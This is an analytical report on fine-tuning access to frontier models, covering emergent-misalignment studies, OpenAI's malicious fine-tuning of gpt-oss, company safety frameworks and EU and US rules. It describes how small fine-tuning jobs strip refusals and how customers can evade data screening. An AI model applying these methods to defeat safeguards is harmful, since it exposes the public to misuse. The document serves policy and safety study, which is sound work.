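None of the published researcher programs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google seems to offer fine-tuning of a frontier model. OpenAI's program provides credits for its publicly available models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Researchers could once spend such credits on fine-tuning, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service no longer accepts new users. Anthropic also gives safety researchers free credits, but said in 2025 that it couldn't offer access to nonpublic or experimental models through the program. No public Claude model appears to be open to fine-tuning.

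Researchers can still pay for fine-tuning like anyone else. Google's service is the best option among closed models because it offers Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small but recent model. Existing customers of OpenAI's service can train GPT-4.1 until the service closes. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1 in June because it was the largest frontier model available for fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service.

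Researchers who rely on ordinary customer access can lose it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warned that developers may suspend researchers' accounts for testing safeguards and that few developers have an adequate appeals process. Fraser and colleagues later lost part of their experiment to such a suspension.

Private arrangements may give outside researchers more access. According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has said publicly that OpenAI gave it pre-release access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. That lets an evaluator see what the model does when nothing blocks its answers, but not how it changes after a customer fine-tunes it.

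After January 6, 2027, outsiders can no longer train new misaligned versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. The versions they have already trained will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. If someone then proposes a better explanation of the original result, only OpenAI will be able to test it on GPT-4o.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

The usual reply is that researchers can use open-weight models, and it is a strong one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million documents from an open collection of training text and traced the features to stories about villains and domination. Outsiders could not do this with GPT-4o because its training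 data is private.

Open-weight models have also improved. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that the best ones were too weak for some research questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with two large open-weight Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

But the results depend heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, then scored the models' answers for alignment from 0 to 10. They trained each open-weight model twice with different random seeds. The table shows how much worse the models scored when trained on insecure code.

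| Model | Parameters | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion (outside estimate) | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 |
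| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent or significant effect |

A researcher who picked one of the 12 models at random and trained it once would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. Size explains part of the difference between models, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and its Base version are the same size and differ in their later training. The training data also matters, since reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried it on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open-weight models, found that fine-tuning made all of them less coherent, so some strange answers may reflect damage to the model rather than misalignment.

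Results don't carry over reliably even between one company's models. In the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the team asked for code. If OpenAI had opened only its small model to fine-tuning, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Haiku, the team might have concluded that OpenAI's models didn't have this problem. They would probably still have found the effect in an open-weight Qwen model, where it was also strong, but OpenAI could have replied that its models were different.

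Open-weight models are good enough for discovering many effects of fine-tuning, and better than closed models for explaining them. But researchers can't use them to determine whether a particular closed model has the same weakness or whether its provider's protections work. To find out, independent researchers have to fine-tune the closed model through the provider's own service.

A few dozen approved research groups could repeat the important open-weight experiments on each new frontier model, without the developer opening it to every customer. But a developer should be careful about how it approves them. Bucknall and Trager suggest access for trusted researchers working on relevant projects, but Betley described his team's discovery as "totally accidental". An application to fine-tune GPT-4o on bad code, to see whether it could recognize that its code was bad, might not have looked very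 relevant to safety. Approving the researchers and letting them choose their experiments would make accidental discoveries like this more likely.

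## Company safety frameworks and the gpt-oss test

A developer can fine-tune its own model before release to find out what fine-tuning does to it, rather than wait for outside researchers, and it has better equipment than almost any of them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it, then measured the result.

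Developers' safety frameworks set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection, so they are the natural place to require such a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing fine-tuned versions of a model when the company plans to release the model's weights, but is vaguer about fine-tuning services. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers.

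### A deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had often estimated the danger by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will fine-tune it. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

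They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The training had two aims:

- **Removing refusals.** The team used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
- **Adding skill.** For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

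The team tested whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss model would reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before release. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it can, for example, automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both areas, so the team used it for comparison.

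Malicious fine-tuning made gpt-oss much better at the biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer and partly because it became more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the best of the open-weight models in the comparison, usually by a small margin.

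In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated company networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches.

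Fine-tuning seems to unlock abilities a model already has more easily than it adds new ones. But gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so it may have had less to gain than other models. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6-Cyber did become better than ordinary Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the weights.

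### Outside reviewers and a smaller gap

Wallace and colleagues thank three outside reviewers for feedback: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who studies AI hacking agents. The paper doesn't record what the team changed in response, so it's hard to tell whether the reviewers caught anything serious.

SecureBio also helped run four more biology tests, and the results were less reassuring than those of OpenAI's own tests. On average across the four, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, when R1 could also browse the web. The paper's abstract states without qualification that the fine-tuned model underperforms o3, which is a fair summary of OpenAI's tests but not of SecureBio's.

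The difference matters because o3 may not have been far below the High threshold. By the time of the study, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High is still plausible, but the margin was probably smaller than the abstract suggests.

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open-weight models is better supported. The team maliciously fine-tuned only their own model and compared it with ordinary versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. An attacker could have fine-tuned those too, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far ahead gpt-oss was.

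### The same test for a closed model

OpenAI ran the test because people could modify gpt-oss after its release. It wrote that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The same reasoning applies to a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning, because people can then modify that model too.

The test is easier to design for a closed model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it with any method, including methods nobody has invented yet. A customer of a hosted service can only upload examples or a grader and choose among a few settings. The developer can therefore try the most dangerous combinations itself and repeat the test whenever it adds a training method.

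It would make sense to run the attack first with the screening of training data switched off. If the most dangerous model the service can produce is still below High, the developer doesn't need perfect screening to prevent the worst harms. If the model reaches High, the developer should repeat the attack with screening on to find out how much of the danger it removes. The developer would also have to test the filters and monitoring on the fine-tuned model, since they would be the only safeguards left if the screening failed.

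The gpt-oss study contains part of such a test. OpenAI had removed some biology data from gpt-oss's original training. To find out whether this had made the model less capable, the team compared it with the closed model o4-mini, which they had trained not to refuse. At the time, any organization that passed OpenAI's identity check could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, which suggests that o4-mini without its refusals was also below High.

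That is decent evidence that OpenAI was right to let customers fine-tune o4-mini. But the team was studying a different question and published the result three months after the fine-tuning service opened. They also describe removing o4-mini's refusals, but they don't report training a version to be as capable as possible.

The strongest models of 2026 need a different test. OpenAI has treated GPT-5.4 as High in both biology and cybersecurity since its release in March, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A fine-tuned GPT-5.4 can't pass a test that requires it to stay below High, because the ordinary model is already treated as High. OpenAI relied on safeguards to release the model, so before letting customers fine-tune it, OpenAI would need to show that those safeguards still work afterward.

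It would also need to check that customers couldn't raise the model to "Critical", the next level. In cybersecurity, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

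| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to test fine-tuned versions? | Yes, "if the weights will be released" | No specific requirement |
| What is the stated concern? | What an attacker could do with the access they are likely to have | Misuse through the company's products, and theft of the weights |
| Does opening a fine-tuning service trigger a new assessment? | Yes, if earlier reports are "no longer reasonably applicable" | Not by itself |

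OpenAI says its tests should match the access it expects attackers to have, and gives the release of weights as an example. Customers of a fine-tuning service have more access than people who can only send prompts, so the rule seems to call for testing fine-tuned models there too. But because the only example is about weights, a team in a hurry could easily read the rule as covering only weight releases.

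The framework also requires OpenAI to test a version of each model that almost never refuses. This covers much of the danger, since removing refusals is the easiest kind of malicious fine-tuning. From this test, a developer can learn roughly what a customer could get by removing refusals, but not how much new skill a customer could add.

OpenAI's rule about new assessments is the clearest treatment of fine-tuning services in either document. It lists "enabling finetuning" alongside releasing weights as a change that can bring an existing model back under review if the change makes earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards outdated. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

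It's hard for outsiders to see whether this rule has any effect. OpenAI opened o4-mini to reinforcement fine-tuning 22 days after adopting it. If the company judged that its existing reports still covered the model, it could go ahead without a new assessment, and the framework doesn't clearly require it to publish that judgment. A short public note giving the reasons would take OpenAI very little effort.

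According to a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from a model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. The gpt-oss results give some support to this assumption in cybersecurity. It is least safe for a model just below High, because a small gain would be enough to reach High.

These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, though OpenAI still used it to rate Astra in September. OpenAI also uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is written around the company's legal duties.

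Anthropic asks for arguments more than for particular tests. For a model that could help someone with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong case that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A fine-tuning service is presumably a product surface, so the case would have to cover it. For more dangerous models, Anthropic also mentions people who modify a model, but only "unauthorized" modification, which doesn't include fine-tuning by paying customers because they have permission.

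Anthropic assesses its publicly available models in Risk Reports every three to six months, and publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. Opening an existing model to fine-tuning doesn't trigger such an analysis. The company promises to report noteworthy changes to the protections it has described, so fine-tuning access would probably appear in a later Risk Report, possibly after customers had been training the model for months. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer might check it earlier, since the officer reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. Those would probably include a deal like the one that put Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's service.

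The omission has little practical effect while no Claude model seems to be open to fine-tuning, but it would matter if Anthropic offered fine-tuning again. Anthropic could fix the omission by adding one sentence that commits it to assessing the models customers could make before it opens the service.

Neither framework helps much with lesser harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy addresses catastrophes on a similar or larger scale. A school tutoring app that accidentally stops refusing harmful requests falls far below either threshold, so both companies would have to handle it through their ordinary product rules.

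### Google DeepMind and the access matrix

Kembery and Reed (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that Google DeepMind's framework at the time didn't address how a model's risk might depend on the kind of access people had to it. They made the same criticism of OpenAI's framework, which has since added the rule about enabling fine-tuning. Their criticism of Google concerns the 2024 text, so it doesn't show what Google checked before it opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning in November 2026.

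Kembery and Reed want each developer to adopt a "Responsible Access Policy". The developer would test what a model can do under each kind of access, assess the groups that might receive it, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. They worry that without such a policy, developers decide case by case and may choose the kind of access that sells best even if it helps malicious users. They also consider the harms of giving too little access, such as slower safety research and useful products that nobody builds.

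Their main tool is an access assessment matrix that pairs four kinds of access with four groups of users, from governments to the general public. The kinds of access are a chat interface, a service for sending prompts, a fine-tuning service and downloadable weights. Each of the 16 combinations gets one of three ratings. The best rating means there is strong evidence that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, the middle one means more research is needed, and the worst means the risks might outweigh the benefits.

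The developer needs only four sets of capability tests to cover the 16 cells, because what a model can do depends on the kind of access. The developer then has to judge how likely each group is to misuse the capabilities those tests reveal.

Kembery and Reed offer the matrix as an example with hypothetical ratings. Here is one way to fill in the fine-tuning part for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Who could fine-tune the model | Rating | Reasons |
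|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Safe and highly beneficial | There are few of them, and fine-tuning helps them find abilities that prompts miss |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Safe and highly beneficial for auditors; more research needed for companies | Auditors can work on the developer's servers for a short time, while companies may put the fine-tuned model in front of the public |
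| Research community | More research needed | Outside researchers have made important discoveries this way, but a leaked dataset for removing refusals would help attackers |
| General public | Risks might outweigh benefits | OpenAI's own training raised compliance with advanced hacking requests from 2% to 95%, and customers can evade data screening |

For Claude 3 Haiku, even the general public would probably get the best rating in 2026, because stronger open-weight models are easy to obtain. So a developer needs a new matrix for each model and has to update it as the alternatives improve.

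The table's categories are too broad. Approved companies, such as Microsoft's customers for GPT-5, are the most important group commercially but have no row of their own. They fit best among "trusted partners", but a bank that wants to sort its mail is very different from a safety auditor. Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning should also have separate columns, because a grader on the customer's own server is much harder to inspect than a training file.

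The proposal's most useful part may be the commitments made in advance. For a decision such as opening fine-tuning to the public, Kembery and Reed suggest a report on the tests, the risks and benefits, and what would change the developer's mind. Where the evidence is unclear, they suggest a trial period with close monitoring. With such a report, OpenAI's fine-tuning customers would have known in advance what could lead the company to close the service, and safety researchers would have known why it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning but not GPT-5.

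### Which protections survive fine-tuning

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the protections that frontier developers use or are studying. The forum is an industry body of such developers, so its report is a reasonable guide to what they considered established in June 2025.

Fine-tuning can weaken several of the protections. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, but a customer can put the knowledge back through fine-tuning. They can try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but a small set of examples may restore the knowledge. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough.

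Protections outside the model, such as separate classifiers and account controls, hold up better under fine-tuning. Probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, are less certain to hold up. Developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of a model, so a provider with thousands of fine-tuned versions would have to test whether one probe works on all of them.

The report also covers protections for fine-tuning services. The developer could vet users, check their data for harmful patterns, send borderline cases to a human reviewer, and compare the model's safety before and after training. The comparison could also reveal a suspicious gain in capability, which a test of refusals alone would miss.

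Surprisingly, the Frontier Model Forum lists all this under "promising research directions" and says what developers "could" do, although OpenAI had by then been screening customers' data for almost two years. Perhaps the forum considered the existing methods too unreliable to present as standard practice, which would fit what the UK AI Security Institute had found a few months before. The forum, which represents the industry, was still treating the safety of fine-tuning services as unfinished work when companies were already selling them.

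### How well could an outsider do it?

All of these proposals depend on the developer's estimate of how dangerous other people could make its model. The gpt-oss team made their estimate using OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match, and assumed the attacker had a large budget. But they may still have underestimated what an attacker could do, because they had fairly little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only basic tools.

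They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live system probably couldn't, because the failures would attract attention.

Customers may also have private data that the developer lacks, such as a drug company's unpublished laboratory results. Wallace and colleagues note that training for harmless purposes, such as general science, can also give a model dangerous skills. A developer can't fully simulate such training without the customer's data, so besides testing before launch, it would have to test each finished model in sensitive fields.

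Developers also make mistakes when they test their own models. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But these techniques were well known and required no training, so a company that overlooked them could also miss a better way to fine-tune.

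OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The GPT-5.4 system card likewise warns that fine-tuning could bring out more ability than the company's tests had. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the "worst-case" in the title of the gpt-oss paper, because the study found only the worst that one capable team could do with the methods of mid-2025.

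A developer can allow for later improvements in fine-tuning methods by leaving a safety margin. In an invented example, a model becomes too dangerous at 70 points on some test. The ordinary version scores 50, and the developer's best fine-tuned version scores 60. If better methods add three points every six months, the ten-point margin lasts 20 months. OpenAI will have let customers train GPT-4.1 for almost 21 months by the time its fine-tuning service closes.

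With a closed model, the developer can repeat the test every six months and stop new training once the remaining margin is smaller than the expected gain before the next test. In this example, the best fine-tuned version would score 69 after 18 months. Another three points would put it over the limit, so the developer should stop new training then. It should also retest the versions customers have already made, since better tools and prompts can improve them without further training.

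Nobody knows the rate of improvement. Anthropic's first policy required a fixed safety buffer between its models and the dangerous level, but its tests in one area turned out not to be designed to show whether that buffer existed. The company dropped the specific figure in 2024, saying the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict the right one. The replacement policy called for new tests after six months of accumulated improvements in training methods, a rule well suited to fine-tuning. The current policy has Risk Reports on a similar schedule but no longer lists such improvements as a reason to test again.

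Regular retesting is worth much less for open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a problem can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Wallace and colleagues warn against comparing each open-weight release only with existing models. Each may look acceptable because it is only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of such releases could still reach High or Critical. They recommend also judging each release by its absolute danger. A developer deciding whether to offer fine-tuning should do the same, or it could use each offer to justify the next.

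## How laws and official guidance treat fine-tuned models

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety frameworks and can change them, whereas a law can give a company duties it didn't choose. When a customer fine-tunes a model, lawmakers have to decide whether those duties belong to the customer, the original developer or both.

Under the European Union's rules, which are the most precise, a customer who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only after a very large amount of further training. In practice, nearly all of those duties stay with the original developer. American rules rarely deal with customers' fine-tuning directly.

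### The one-third rule in Europe

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

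The EU's AI Act recognizes that people can fine-tune one model into another, but it doesn't specify when someone who does so becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the amount of compute (the number of operations) spent on the modification, with a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model.

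The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. The customer and the original developer train the same model, so its size roughly cancels out. The test is therefore close to whether the customer trained on a third as many tokens as the developer did.

A company above the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties for such models. A separate code of practice sets out measures that providers can adopt to meet their duties, but a fine-tuning customer has these duties only if it exceeds the threshold.

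The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation.

### How far customers are from the line

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission gives a formula for estimating the compute of many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats. The formula is for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of them, so the table counts only active parameters, assumed to be 100 billion. The job sizes are invented, except that OpenAI's model for the legal company Harvey involved the equivalent of 10 billion tokens.

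| Job | Tokens | Operations | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of 500 tokens each, five passes | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | About 220 million times |
| An ordinary customer's job | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | More than 550,000 times |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning: 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each, ten passes | 1.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | About 2,600 times |
| A project the size of Harvey's | 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | More than 550 times |
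| The smallest job that reaches the line | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | None |

The reinforcement figure includes the operations used to generate the model's attempts, which probably count under the Commission's rules for privately generated training data. Even if the Commission added all of a customer's jobs together, a company running the ordinary job every day would take about 1,500 years to reach the threshold.

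Customers often don't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the threshold for models with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ operations, instead of a third of the actual figure. The threshold can therefore depend, oddly, on what the customer knows. If a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ operations without disclosing it, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ for a customer who knew the figure, but 50 times lower for one who didn't know and couldn't estimate it. This hardly matters for hosted fine-tuning, because customers use far less compute than either threshold.

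The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* likewise says that companies become providers by fine-tuning "only in exceptional circumstances". The most likely exceptions are probably companies such as Cursor, which do extensive reinforcement learning on open-weight models.

### Why compute misses lost safeguards

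Compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards because removing safeguards takes very little compute. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened the model's safeguards far more than fine-tuning on Alpaca, a much larger collection of ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca would still count as the more serious modification under a rule based on compute.

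Compute limits can also miss large gains in ability. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, discuss this in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, including fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools. Most of these techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They also point out that a company can stop training just below a compute limit.

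Aviation regulators judge a change to an aircraft by its effects, as the GovAI researchers describe in a comparison of industries. A change is minor if it doesn't appreciably affect things like weight, balance and structural strength, regardless of how many hours the mechanics worked. The equivalent for a language model would be to measure what it refuses and what it can do before and after fine-tuning.

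The Commission's choice of compute as the measure still has advantages. A startup can estimate its compute before it begins fine-tuning, but it can't test the fine-tuned model until afterward. People are also less likely to disagree about how much compute was used than about how dangerous a model has become.

The one-third line is also only "indicative". The Commission's basic test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, including its systemic risk, so it could argue that a customer who deliberately removed a frontier model's refusals had become a provider despite using hardly any compute. The customer could reply that the FAQ ties provider status specifically to the one-third line. I think the Commission would have the better legal argument, but a company that had relied on the FAQ would have reason to feel misled.

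### What stays with the developer

If the customer doesn't become a provider, the original developer is normally the only company with a provider's duties for the model. It's less clear how far those duties extend to the customer's version. The European Commission says in a footnote that it will decide case by case who modified the model, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. Its example is fine-tuning through a developer's online service.

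The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, so it may count as the one modifying the model when a customer fine-tunes it. If so, the customer's version is part of the original model's "lifecycle", which the Commission reads as including all later development by the provider or on its behalf. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout this lifecycle, including before key decisions, and opening a fine-tuning service looks like such a decision.

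Even if the customer counts as the modifier, the developer probably can't ignore fine-tuning. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Findings from 2023 showed that a small fine-tuning job can remove a model's refusals, so a developer could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable.

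Some of the arrangements described earlier are harder to classify. OpenAI developed GPT-5, Microsoft runs the fine-tuning service, and the customer supplies the tasks and the grader. Under Microsoft's plan for licensed weights, the weights are stored in the customer's part of Azure, so the customer may control them. The customer would still be far below the one-third threshold, and Microsoft might not be able to see what the customer had made.

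In 2022, OpenAI seemed to suggest to European officials that its safety measures should keep its models out of the act's "high risk" class. Systemic risk is a different class, but the Commission rejects the same kind of argument for it in the guidelines. A provider can count its safeguards toward its duty to reduce risk, but can't use them to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Because a model's refusals don't affect this classification, the model doesn't move into a stricter class when a customer removes them.

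These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, order a provider to recall one, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1 is one of these models, but OpenAI will have stopped serving fine-tuned versions of it by then. GPT-5 came out five days after the cutoff, so it doesn't get the extension.

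A customer that builds a fine-tuned model into a product may still have separate duties under the act, as the provider of an AI "system". This matters for products like the school tutoring app, which could harm a pupil without posing any systemic risk.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it places no duties on fine-tuning services. In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and protects whistleblowers.

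New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's self-serve platform will accept its last fine-tuning jobs five days later.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both count later fine-tuning toward the total, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Counting fine-tuning mainly affects developers. For example, if a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model is covered. In New York, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. That threshold is about 17 million times the compute used in the ordinary customer's job in the table.

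Under the RAISE Act, offering fine-tuning of a frontier model counts as deploying it, because the act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The act defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

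If a developer opens fine-tuning on the day it releases a model, one report can cover both the model and the fine-tuning. If it opens fine-tuning six months later, the model is neither new nor modified, so the act doesn't clearly require another report. Customers' versions might count as substantially modified, but a large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough. It could define "substantial" narrowly enough to exclude nearly every customer's fine-tuning job.

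The act may have more effect by making large developers keep their promises. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. For example, if OpenAI's framework for New York includes its current rule about when enabling fine-tuning calls for a new review, ignoring that rule could be a violation. These penalties are harder to apply to a company with a vague framework, because it has made fewer specific commitments.

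Under the act, making a model available mainly for evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it, so a developer could let outside auditors fine-tune an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

New York's lawmakers also removed a clause that would have covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a frontier model's outputs (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Most of the models that developers now let customers fine-tune are small, and some may have needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in which case the law would not cover them.

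According to CalMatters, an older California law requires developers to document their training data online when they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. A customer that fine-tunes a model and releases it to the public may therefore have to describe the data it used. That description would help outsiders understand where the model came from, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

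### Federal guidance and the June 2026 order

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, drafted voluntary guidance on misuse called AI 800-1. The first public draft concentrated on the companies that originally develop a model. It said that downstream developers also have a role in managing misuse but were "not the focus of this document". It gave cloud companies more responsibility when they lead a model's deployment, a description that would fit Microsoft's and Amazon's fine-tuning services.

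In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues asked NIST to recommend that developers consider, before each deployment, whether to restrict how downstream developers can adjust the model. This is a modest request, since a developer could consider restrictions and decide against them. But it would at least make the developer think about fine-tuning separately from ordinary use.

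The draft's definition of the models it covered was more promising. It was based partly on a 2023 executive order that included models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at dangerous tasks. A developer that took this seriously would have to find out what fine-tuning could do, even if the model seemed harmless without it.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't mention fine-tuning or modified models. It requires the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

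If a customer fine-tunes a model that was just below the threshold and makes it much better at hacking, the order doesn't ask anyone to send the new version back for testing. If the customer then uses it to break into computers, the attorney general has instructions from the White House to prioritize prosecution under existing criminal laws. Prosecution may deter some criminals, but it comes too late to prevent the attack.

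| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach fine-tuning services? | Does it put duties on customers who fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Probably, through the developer's continuing duty to assess systemic risk | Model duties only above about a third of the original compute |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Indirectly, through published frameworks and reports | Almost never |
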